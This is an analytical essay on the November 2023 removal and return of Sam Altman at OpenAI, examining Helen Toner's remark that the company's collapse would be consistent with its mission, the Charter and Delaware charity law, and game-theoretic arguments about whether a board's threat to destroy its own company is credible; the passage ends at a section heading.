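# Whether a board willing to destroy its company can be a credible safety check

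## What did OpenAI's board say and do in November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later the same board agreed to take him back. In between, people inside the company warned the directors that OpenAI would collapse without him. One director, Helen Toner, replied that a collapse would be consistent with the organisation's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that does most tasks better than most people) benefits all of humanity.

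Some AI developers have given their boards powers meant to put safety or public benefit ahead of profit. At the extreme, a board can use these powers to end the company, or can stand by while it ends. Commentators call this the nuclear option, or more plainly, the destructive option. The debate over whether it can restrain a developer starts from what OpenAI's directors did, and what Toner said, in those few days.

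### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Training larger models cost more than a nonprofit could raise, so it set up a commercial subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to take money from private investors. The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning that investors' returns were limited. The nonprofit's board kept control, and the mission ranked above investors' gains, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Most accounts date this arrangement to 2019, but O'Brien's *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (2023) says that the subsidiary was incorporated in 2018 and that nearly all the staff moved into it.

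Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI asked each investor to sign the same undertaking as its employees, that the founding charter "always comes first". (The Charter is OpenAI's 2018 public statement of principles, not its legal certificate of incorporation.) Microsoft, the main investor, had put in billions of dollars and supplied much of the computing power for OpenAI's models, but it had no seat on the board.

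The directors therefore had no duty to maximise profit. The Wall Street Journal wrote that their mandate was to "humanity", not to investors, in a December 2023 interview with Toner that Kanebridge News syndicated as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. How far that freed them to let the company fail is a difficult legal question.

Six people sat on the board in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had joined the board in 2021. Four votes were enough to remove the chief executive, and the three outsiders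 had them once Sutskever sided with them.

### From the removal to the return

- Friday 17 November. At about noon Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Formula One race. He had expected to meet Sutskever and found the three independent directors there too, as The Japan Times (2023) recounted. Sutskever told him that he was fired. OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and it made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. In a separate call Sutskever told Brockman that he was off the board. The directors meant Brockman to stay on as president; he quit the same day.
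- Saturday 18 November. Talks began about bringing Altman and Brockman back, and went on through the weekend.
- Sunday 19 November. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch, in what Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* counted among the "seismic events" of the weekend.
- Monday 20 November. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Most of OpenAI's staff signed an open letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the removal, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported.
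- Tuesday 21 November. The board agreed to Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs, and two newcomers came in: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Toner announced her formal resignation at the end of the month.

### The remark about destruction

Toner made her remark in a meeting sometime between the Friday and the Monday. No recording of the meeting is public, and the few available accounts come from people with different stakes in it.

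The staff's letter of 20 November gives the earliest account, and its text appears in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Press reports that week named Toner as the speaker. She gave her own version in the December interview. Sutskever gave his under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for the lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early backer of the company. The exchange about Toner is on page 304 of the transcript. The jury in that case sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

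| Account | Who was pressing the board | What Toner replied |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, 20 November 2023 | OpenAI's senior managers | "Would be consistent with the mission", said of allowing OpenAI's destruction (the letter's "you" is the whole board) |
| Press reports, November 2023 | Altman's executive team | "That would actually be consistent with the mission" |
| Toner's interview, December 2023, in Kanebridge News | A lawyer for OpenAI, with executives in the room | "That would actually be consistent with the mission" |
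| Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | The executives | "Something to the effect of that it is consistent", put "even more directly than that" |

Nobody in this list denies that she said it. The accounts differ little on whom she was answering, because Toner's has both a lawyer and executives present, and Sutskever could easily have remembered a lawyer speaking for management as "the executives". They differ more on the argument she was rebutting. In Toner's account, the lawyer claimed that the directors would breach their legal duties if the company fell apart, which she took for an "intimidation tactic". Her reply then reads as a claim that the directors' first duty was to the nonprofit's purpose, which did not by definition include the company's survival. In Sutskever's account, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away and that this was inconsistent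 with the mission, and Toner flatly contradicted them. That sounds much more like a director telling managers that the outcome they feared most did not frighten her.

It is hard to choose between the two readings. By December, Toner had good reason to prefer the milder one. Sutskever was recalling a meeting almost two years old and did not claim to remember her exact words. He was also answering OpenAI's lawyer, who had put the remark to him in nearly the wording of the staff letter, which Sutskever had signed. Still, he had been on Toner's side at the meeting, and he volunteered that she had been blunter than his paraphrase.

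The better evidence is that Toner said OpenAI's collapse "would", rather than "could", be consistent with its mission. The staff put "would" in quotation marks three days after the removal, and it also appears in the interview Toner gave to correct the record. "Could" appears in that interview only in the lawyer's warning that firing Altman *could* lead to the company's collapse. Softer versions of Toner's reply have circulated as paraphrase. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), for instance, has Toner insisting that even self-destruction "might" fit the mission. "Could be consistent" means only that OpenAI's end would serve humanity in some circumstances, which is hard to dispute for an organisation whose founders feared what they were building. Toner's "would" made the statement about the collapse then in prospect, over the dismissal of one man. Even so,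 "consistent with" means only that the mission did not rule out the collapse, which is a much weaker claim than that the mission required it.

By "that," Toner meant the company's end, though some retellings leave open whether she meant Altman's removal. The two are easy to confuse because she defended both in similar terms in the interview, where she argued that dismissing Altman was consistent with the board's duty to see that AI systems are built responsibly. But Altman had already been removed when she spoke, so "would be" fits his removal badly. She also told the Journal she was trying to convey that the mission did not by definition require OpenAI to continue existing, and Sutskever understood her the same way.

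The word "company" is also ambiguous. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI* took Toner to mean that the for-profit arm was dispensable, which would leave the nonprofit and its purpose intact. The Journal's text refers simply to OpenAI. A director of the nonprofit would more naturally mean the for-profit arm, but the executives in the room worked for the business and may not have heard the distinction.

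The staff letter changed the remark in two ways. First, it attributed the remark to the whole board, although no account reports another director agreeing with Toner, and Sutskever testified that he did not. Second, it referred to "allowing" the company to be destroyed, a word that appears in neither the press's nor Toner's version of her reply. The addition makes a judgement about what the mission permits sound more like a plan. Toner said in December that she and her colleagues had "all worked very hard" to keep the company succeeding, and no account reports her announcing that the board would let OpenAI fail.

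Before the crisis, Platformer's writer asked Toner whether she would really use the board's power to halt OpenAI's pursuit of AGI. She demurred, and he conceded that he had worded the question badly, as if she might shut down the whole company. So she seems to have given no public answer about destroying the company before November 2023, and the answer she gave then came during a dispute about something else.

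### Why the directors removed Altman

The directors have given the same reason for removing Altman since they announced the decision. It was not that they wanted to slow down a dangerous technology and were ready to wreck the company to do so, though the remark might suggest that.

The board announced on 17 November that it had lost confidence in Altman because his lack of candour was hindering its work. The next day, staff received a message that the removal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, according to a New York Times story carried by the Deccan Herald. Toner wrote on X when she resigned (hlntnr, 2023) that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied any desire to slow OpenAI's work. Testifying at the Musk trial in May 2026, she described "a pattern of behavior" with no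 single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

Much of this rests on Toner's word, but other evidence supports it. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) described more than a year of quarrels, including a long deadlock over filling vacant seats. Before the removal, Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo they had requested. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that he thought Altman should be dismissed, and that he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear". He also admitted that much of the material came from Murati and that he had not checked parts of it with the people concerned, which is a reason to be cautious about the memo's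 details.

Toner had also quarrelled with Altman. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that criticised the launch of ChatGPT for setting off a rush among large technology companies and praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for holding back its chatbot. Altman told her she had harmed OpenAI, then approached other directors about removing her. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that when the directors compared what he had said to them, they concluded he had misled one of them about what another thought. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her.

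Some of the complaints did concern safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, says that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. In May 2024 Toner also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). A board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it about safety approvals has a safety problem of a sort. But the board's remedy was to replace the chief executive, and nothing in the record suggests that it meant to stop or slow the research.

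The directors thought OpenAI would be better off without Altman. "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI," Toner told the Journal. They had not set out to destroy the company and had not prepared for its collapse. People familiar with the matter said the directors were surprised by how ready staff were to quit and how strongly management sided with Altman. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

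## Did OpenAI's charter and the law allow its board to let the company fail?

Three documents written years earlier had partly settled the question Toner and OpenAI's lawyer were arguing about. The technology blogger Willison (2026) dates the first, OpenAI's Charter, to April 2018. The certificate of incorporation sets the nonprofit's purpose in law. The operating agreement is the contract that governed the for-profit subsidiary, and it bound every investor and employee.

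OpenAI's governing documents allowed the board to let the company end if that served the mission, and required the company to stop competing in one narrow case. Delaware law, which governs the nonprofit, gave the directors considerable discretion in judging what served the mission. It also required them to look after the charity's assets and to inform themselves before acting, and the board of November 2023 had a weaker case that it had met these two duties.

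### The Charter

OpenAI wrote in its Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward someone else's interests, and normally that person, or an official acting for them, can sue over a breach. Humanity cannot sue, so the sentence is better read as a ranking of interests than as a legal rule. The next sentence supports this reading because it concerns money. In it, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. A director could rely on this passage to put the public ahead of the company, so in that sense it permits the board to let the company fail but doesn't require it to.

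The promise about rivals is stronger. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

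This is the only clause that requires anything close to the company's end, and a company that stopped competing could still survive by supplying researchers and computing power to the leader. OpenAI (2019) read the promise more broadly when it announced its for-profit arm, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". The Charter does not mention a merger.

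The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and will assist it instead. It names no outside judge of which projects qualify, so OpenAI would decide. The directors explored a merger with Anthropic during the crisis, but no account reports that they concluded Anthropic was within two years of AGI. The promise therefore does little to justify letting the company collapse over Sam Altman's dismissal.

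Toner's reply is closest to a line near the top of the Charter, in which OpenAI says it will try to build safe AGI itself but "will also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to reach the same result. On this wording, the mission can succeed without the company. Greg Brockman, who later quit over Altman's removal, made the same point in a 2019 interview: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." The quotation is in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, former OpenAI employees and others to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

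But the line applies only if OpenAI's work helps others and those others succeed. A company that broke up in a quarrel and left nothing useful behind would not meet those conditions. So the line expressly permits only a handover, though it does not forbid other endings.

The Charter also contains an argument against Toner's position. Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turns out, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A nonprofit that had lost its research company would have had little left besides advocacy. Technical leadership is a means to the mission, so the mission takes priority, but a director willing to let the company fail would still have needed a response to this argument.

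The Charter is probably not enforceable on its own. It gained legal weight through the subsidiary's operating agreement, which gave the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The May follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), quotes that provision and treats it as a contractual change to the subsidiary's fiduciary duties.

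A director facing the same lawyer today would have less to cite. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission and set out five principles, but he did not mention a fiduciary duty to humanity or promise to stop and assist. He wrote that OpenAI expects that it will sometimes have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) compared the new text with the old fiduciary line. OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, and Altman did not explain whether the new principles replace it.

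### The warning to investors

By 2023 the for-profit side consisted of several entities, whose structure Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) described in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit owned a small management company, which controlled both OpenAI LP and a further subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, where Microsoft held its stake. The nonprofit's board therefore governed the whole business without the nonprofit needing to own most of it.

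OpenAI Global's operating agreement opened with the ordinary warning that the investment was high-risk and investors could lose their capital. More unusually, it also stated that the company "may never make a profit" and was under no obligation to make one, and that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

OpenAI's warning to investors uses the word "donation" because it "may be difficult to know what role money will play" in a world after AGI. This describes what might happen to investors if OpenAI succeeded, though commentators often read it as notice that the board might destroy the company. The lines about losing capital and never making a profit are more useful to Toner, since they apply whatever causes the losses.

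The warning permits the board to leave investors with nothing, but it does not instruct the board to do so or mention closing the company. It removes one objection to letting the company fail, which is that investors had a right to have their money put first. Employees had accepted the same ranking, which OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement would hold "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A warning about returns does not cancel OpenAI's other commitments, such as salaries, customer contracts and the supply agreement with Microsoft.

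### What directors of a Delaware charity owe

Directors of an ordinary business corporation owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* says they owe loyalty to the corporation and its "residual claimants", the people entitled to whatever remains after the debts are paid, who are usually the shareholders. A business board that let a healthy company collapse for the good of humanity would therefore struggle to defend itself.

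OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. Its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit entity "in light of its charitable purposes", as Aprill and colleagues put it. Delaware judges still apply much of corporate law to charities, with a relevant addition.

That addition comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation. Fred Kirby, the foundation's only remaining member, had secretly made his wife and children members, and together they voted his siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them. The judges let the result stand because they found no harm to the foundation or its beneficiaries. They said they would defer to a charity's decisions that are valid on their face, as they would to the business judgement of a company's directors. But they added that those who control a charity have "a special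 duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the goals, or that jeopardises the assets, is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the charity's legal powers.

The second half of that rule, read literally, counts against Toner. The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was by far its most valuable asset, and the company's collapse would have endangered it whatever the reason.

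The literal reading can't be right, though, because charities exist to use up assets. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), the directors of another family foundation had given about 55% of its assets, some $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes, in order to end a feud between two factions. The court upheld the gift and left its size to the board's judgement. It later cited *Denckla* in *Oberly* to support its sentence about goals and assets. The duty to protect assets therefore most plausibly forbids wasting them or diverting them from the charity's purpose, but allows spending them on that purpose. *Denckla* is a limited precedent, however, because the foundation's certificate told directors to use the principal as well as the income, and the money went to a charity with almost identical aims. Neither case involved a charity that let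 an operating business collapse.

OpenAI's wording of its purpose therefore matters a good deal, and it has used several versions. Aprill and colleagues quote a certificate under which the nonprofit is "to provide for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. Its tax return for 2021 gives the mission as "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity". A charity with either purpose would struggle to argue that losing its research company was consistent with its mission. But OpenAI amended its articles in April 2020, and Not for Private Gain quotes the amended purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Others might achieve that outcome if OpenAI's company failed. Under *Denckla*, the certificate and by-laws determine what a charity may do with its property, so the amended articles take precedence over the tax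 return and support Toner's position.

Under the law, a purpose can also outlive the organisation serving it. The foundation in *Denckla* had taken over the assets of an earlier cancer-research charity, and its certificate required its property to go toward the same purposes if it dissolved. When the terms of a charitable gift become impossible to carry out, courts can adapt them to what the donor would have wanted, a power called *cy pres* (Brody, 2004). This supports Toner's general point, but courts can only redirect what is left. If the researchers have gone and the stake is worthless, the purpose still exists legally, but very little remains to carry it out.

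Enforcing these duties falls mainly to Delaware's attorney general rather than to investors. In a case about another foundation, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) said the attorney general has a "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect the beneficiaries of charities under Delaware law. Directors who have lost their seats can also go to court, as Kirby's siblings did. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, state law also lets the attorney general sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. The advocacy group Public Citizen reminded him of this power and urged him to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit had taken control of its nonprofit.

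Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* reports that Delaware's attorney general committed during Musk's lawsuit to protecting OpenAI's "mission and its obligations to the public". The California Attorney General (2025) used the same kind of authority to sign a memorandum with OpenAI over its restructuring.

### The lawyer's claim

In Robison's retelling of Toner's interview, the lawyer attached a demand to the warning about breach of duty: Toner had to resign immediately.

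The warning is too strong legally. A company can fail under careful and loyal directors, and courts consider how directors made their decisions and for whose benefit, not only the outcome. The warning also assumes that the directors owed their duty to the company. Altman had told the US Senate otherwise six months earlier, in testimony that Not for Private Gain quotes: "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." It is also unclear how resigning would have helped. If a director believes that the chief executive is undermining the charity's purpose, resigning because his managers demand it seems more like neglecting the director's duty than fulfilling it.

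Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) took a view closer to that of OpenAI's lawyer. It quoted the staff letter's version of Toner's remark, asked whether current law lets the board put "all of humanity" first to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees, and answered, "We have our doubts." It cited *Oberly* for the rule that for-profit standards measure the duties of nonprofit directors. The sentence it quoted from the judgment records something the Kirby siblings had agreed to. The judges did go on to apply corporate law, so the firm is right about the general rule, but it left out the special duty to charitable goals that appears a page later in the judgment. It also did not explain why investors who had signed away priority in the operating agreement should get it back.

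The better legal argument against the board is that it acted carelessly, and the law firm Foley & Lardner makes it persuasively. The firm lists several signs of haste, including Brockman's exclusion from the deliberations. Delaware courts look favourably on directors who consult independent advisers at length, and the firm saw little sign that these directors had. None of the directors seemed to stand to gain personally, which makes disloyalty hard to allege but does not answer a charge of carelessness.

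Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional*, thought the board was right to remove Altman but raised a similar difficulty. Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, pointed out that nonprofit directors must manage assets prudently, and that OpenAI could neither research nor deploy anything if most of its staff quit. *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories were defending nonprofit control, argues that no sale price could make up for losing control of a leading AI company, because no amount of money would buy as much influence over how AGI turns out. If that is right, a board that let most of its staff leave would have lost the same control without being paid for it.

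Toner was right that the mission could outlast the company, and the lawyer was wrong to treat collapse as a breach in itself. But a collapse could be consistent with the mission and still be a poor use of the charity's main asset. To show that this one was a sound use, the directors would have needed to explain what they expected to happen to the technology, who would have it next, and why the public would be better off. They did not explain this in public at the time. A court might still have deferred to them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having given their boards "outsized discretion", and a judge would have had to weigh that discretion against the board's haste.

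### Four acts that the word "destroy" covers

The company's destruction could have happened in at least four ways, which differ in how much the board would have had to do and in how well OpenAI's documents support them. In November 2023, both sides talked about the destruction as if it were one event.

| Act | Does it need a positive decision? | Support in OpenAI's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving the company | Yes | Indirect: the mission ranks above profit |
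| Merging it into a rival | Yes, and the rival must agree | Strong if the rival is close to AGI and safety-conscious |
| Halting its products | Yes | Fair: the company had no obligation to make a profit |
| Accepting mass resignation | No, refusing the staff's demands is enough | Weak: no clause covers it |

The nonprofit could have survived even the most drastic-sounding option, dissolving the company. The board controlled the business through the management company and could presumably have wound up the subsidiary without closing the charity. OpenAI has not published the full operating agreement, so the exact steps are unclear. Before voting, careful directors would want to know what would happen to the trained models and whether the charity would get anything for them. An attorney general would have good reason to object if valuable technology went to private owners for much less than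 it was worth.

That concern is greater for a merger, even though the Charter comes closest to supporting one. *Denckla* protects a gift to another charity with the same purposes, but Anthropic is a for-profit company. The directors would have to be satisfied that the rival was value-aligned and near success, and they would want terms that held it to the mission afterwards. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without a financial stake could vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as a merger with no payouts.

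A halt to products is the mildest of the four and the easiest to reverse. The board could order it for one model or for all of them, and a court would probably treat it as an ordinary business judgement if the directors had looked at the evidence of danger. It would still be expensive, since Foley & Lardner put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $1.6 billion at the time. A halt would destroy the company only if it lasted so long that the money ran out or the staff left.

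When Toner spoke, the company faced collapse through mass resignation, which needed no board vote. The directors' duties still applied, because they had to choose whether to accept an offer under which the staff would stay if Altman returned and the board stepped down. To choose carefully, they needed to find out how many people would really leave, whether those remaining could continue the work, and whether a compromise could keep both the staff and the board's authority. Those questions called for weeks of preparation before the dismissal, but the directors faced them over a weekend.

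## When is a threat to destroy one's own company believable?

The law may let directors sacrifice their company, but that power restrains managers only if they expect the directors to use it. Managers have reason to doubt this, because a board that ends its company loses the researchers, technology and influence it needs to serve its mission.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, studied the same difficulty in wage disputes, house sales and nuclear deterrence. A threat is credible if its target expects the threatener to carry it out if the target doesn't comply. For a board that cares only about the mission, credibility depends mostly on where the company's people and technology would go. If they would scatter, the board can sincerely intend to carry out its threat. If they would move together to a developer that nobody supervises, ending the company would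 make matters worse, so the board needs to bind itself to act or create a risk of collapse that it can't fully control. OpenAI's directors had prepared neither in November 2023, and what Toner said that weekend wasn't really a threat.

### Threats and warnings

Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, since he would presumably rather not. The listener only has to understand a warning, but he also has to believe that the speaker will carry out a threat.

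A board that says it would let its company fail could be giving a warning or making a threat. If the directors think the world is better off without the company than with one they cannot control, they are warning their managers, and need only show that they believe this. If they think losing the company would be worse, they are making a threat, and managers who know their views will expect them to give in.

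Managers will expect the board to back down, because once they have defied it, its threat has failed and ending the company won't undo the defiance. Schelling observed that both sides then have an interest in getting out of the commitment, though they may disagree about how. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so a board has every reason to make threats that it would hate to fulfil, and managers can work that out too.

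A threat to destroy OpenAI would have been more believable from its outside directors than from most owners, who would lose their own money, because none of the directors seemed to have a financial stake in the outcome. But the directors still stood to lose the nonprofit's main means of influencing how AGI turned out, and an asset they had a legal duty to look after.

### Tying one's own hands

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that penalizes backing down or makes it impossible. In Schelling's simplest example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by giving up the choice to pay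 more.

The weakness of this device is that the seller can look for the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. A company could write into its contracts that it will dissolve if managers overrule the board on safety, but this commitment would have the same weakness. Investors, employees and the directors themselves would all have a reason to rewrite the term as soon as it applied.

An automatic trigger would also cause directors legal trouble, because promising to end the company whatever the circumstances would mean giving up the judgement that the law expects of them. The trigger would probably be easier to defend legally if it were in the founding documents, since everyone who joined or invested would have accepted it. Without an automatic trigger, directors keep some discretion, which weakens the threat. As Schelling pointed out, when the terms leave room for interpretation,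 both sides will want to interpret them leniently when it is time to carry out the threat.

The closest OpenAI came to committing in advance was its Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, but this would not have applied to a chief executive who misled his board.

Some people's threats are believed without any commitment device because of what others think of their character. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, cited a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives. The chemist walks about London carrying nitroglycerin, with one hand on the detonator, and the police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. Schelling thought a government that has to look responsible could not rely on this sort of reputation for long. The same goes for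 a board. Directors who seemed eager to wreck their company would frighten managers more, but they would also find it harder to persuade a court that they had weighed the decision.

A threatener can also pass the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling noted that an insurance company's threat to sue is more believable than a private motorist's because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. OpenAI's nonprofit board already resembled such a decision-maker, since it ranked the mission above investors' returns. But directors who care about the mission rather than money will still hesitate to destroy the company if doing so would damage the mission.

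### Why reputation helps little

Insurers gain from carrying out a costly threat because they will meet other claimants. A board can end its company only once.

The chain-store paradox is a well-known puzzle in game theory about reputation. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and one town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1 by using its money elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Fighting the first few entrants to deter the rest seems like the obvious strategy for the chain.

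In the 20th town, however, the chain has no later competitors to deter. A price war there would cost it 2 and gain it nothing, so it shares the market. The last competitor can foresee this and enters. Because the chain will share in town 20 whatever happens in town 19, a fight in town 19 would not deter the last competitor, so the chain shares in town 19 too. The 19th competitor can work this out and also enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so in theory the chain never fights and every competitor enters.

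Few people believe that a real chain would behave like this, which is why the result is called a paradox. Economists have since found ways to explain the early price wars as rational. For example, if competitors suspect that the chain enjoys fighting, then fighting early on can keep that suspicion alive and deter others. But this explanation depends on there being more towns to come, because in the last town the chain has no future competitors to deter.

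A board cannot destroy its company to teach its managers a lesson for next time, because it will have no company or managers left to supervise. Other boards might benefit, since their managers would have seen a board carry out its threat. That could matter to directors whose mission is to benefit humanity, but they would have to weigh this uncertain benefit against the loss of their own organisation.

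A board can still build a reputation through smaller acts. Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into a series of little ones, using foreign aid as an example. A recipient may not believe a donor who threatens to end all aid over a misuse of funds, because the break would hurt both governments. If the donor instead makes a small cut for each small misuse, it can carry out the first few cuts without much harm to itself, and the recipient learns to expect the rest. A board could similarly delay one product, or refuse one release until managers supplied the safety records. It can repeat such steps because they are reversible.

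Managers can also evade oversight gradually. Schelling described how someone facing one huge penalty can proceed in steps too small to justify it. The complaint against Altman was about a series of small evasions, and few people would expect a board to destroy a company over a misleading remark or a release that it heard about late. Threatening to destroy the company is therefore a poor way to prevent gradual evasion, even though enough small evasions can leave a board with no real oversight.

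### When the value of a company can resign

Managers also need to have something to lose. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore studied a related problem in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994). "Inalienability" here means that people cannot permanently sign away their own skills. An entrepreneur may promise an investor that she will stay with a project, but she can always quit, which limits how much she can owe the investor at any time.

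Suppose a project will bring in 100 if its founder stays, but its equipment would sell for only 30 without her. She owes an investor 80, and he has the right to seize the equipment if she doesn't pay. If she threatens to leave, he would do better to accept 40 and keep her at work than to insist on the full debt and end up with equipment worth 30. His legal right is worth roughly what the assets are worth without her, so Hart and Moore's results depend partly on how durable the assets are and how specific they are to the project.

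OpenAI's board was in much the same position as the investor. Its legal powers covered only what the company owned, and the researchers could take their skills elsewhere. If most of them left, the board would control a company that could no longer do the work that made it worth controlling. Managers who could rebuild much of the company under another name would also have less to fear from a threat to close it.

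The comparison is inexact because Hart and Moore wrote about one entrepreneur and a debt, whereas hundreds of employees have to agree to leave before their departure can ruin a company. An AI developer also keeps its trained models when employees leave. OpenAI's models would have kept some value after a walkout, but the company relied on Microsoft for much of the computing power behind them, and they would soon have fallen behind without people to train their successors. So the board's legal powers were worth something, but much less than control of the company as it stood on 16 November.

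### An example with invented numbers

The transfer share is the fraction of a failed company's staff, technology and capability that would pass to another developer. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. The numbers measure how good or bad each outcome is for the mission, not for investors.

Suppose a company that defies its board is worth −4. Having no company is worth −1, because the nonprofit has lost its influence but nobody is misusing the technology. The same capability in the hands of an unsupervised rival is worth −8. Call the transfer share *t*. If the board destroys the company, a fraction *t* of its capability ends up with the rival and the rest disappears, so the outcome is worth

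(1 − *t*) × (−1) + *t* × (−8) = −1 − 7*t*.

Accepting the managers' defiance is worth −4. Destruction is worth −1 − 7*t*, where *t* is the transfer share, so it is better only if *t* is below 3/7, or about 43%. At a transfer share of 0.2, destruction is worth −2.4, and the board can give an honest warning. At 0.9, it is worth −7.3, so even directors who cared only about the mission would prefer to give in, and managers who knew the figures would ignore their threat.

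The result flips if the rival is less dangerous.

| Value of the rival holding the capability | Destruction beats acceptance when *t* is | Value of destruction at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | anything | −1.9 |
| −4 | anything below 1 | −3.7 |
| −5 | below 0.75 | −4.6 |
| −8 | below 0.43 | −7.3 |
| −12 | below 0.27 | −10.9 |

At a transfer share of 0.9, destruction is the better choice only if the rival is worth more than about −4.3, so the rival can be only slightly worse than the defiant company. This is why a merger differs so much from a walkout. When a board merges its company into a developer it trusts, nearly everything transfers, as intended. If that developer is worth −2, a complete transfer is also worth −2, which is still better than accepting defiance.

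The result also depends on how bad a director thinks losing the company would be. A director persuaded by the Charter's case for technical leadership might put the loss at −3 instead of −1. With the original rival at −8, destruction is then worth −3 − 5*t* and beats acceptance only when *t* is below 0.2.

No board will know *t* in advance. If the directors think it equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average is 0.5, and the expected value of destruction is −4.5. They should therefore give in, even though there is an even chance that destruction would have turned out better. The calculation also assumes that harm is proportional to the transfer, which may be wrong. Half of a research team might do much less than half of what the whole team did, or the departing half might include nearly all the most important researchers.

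### A risk that the board does not fully control

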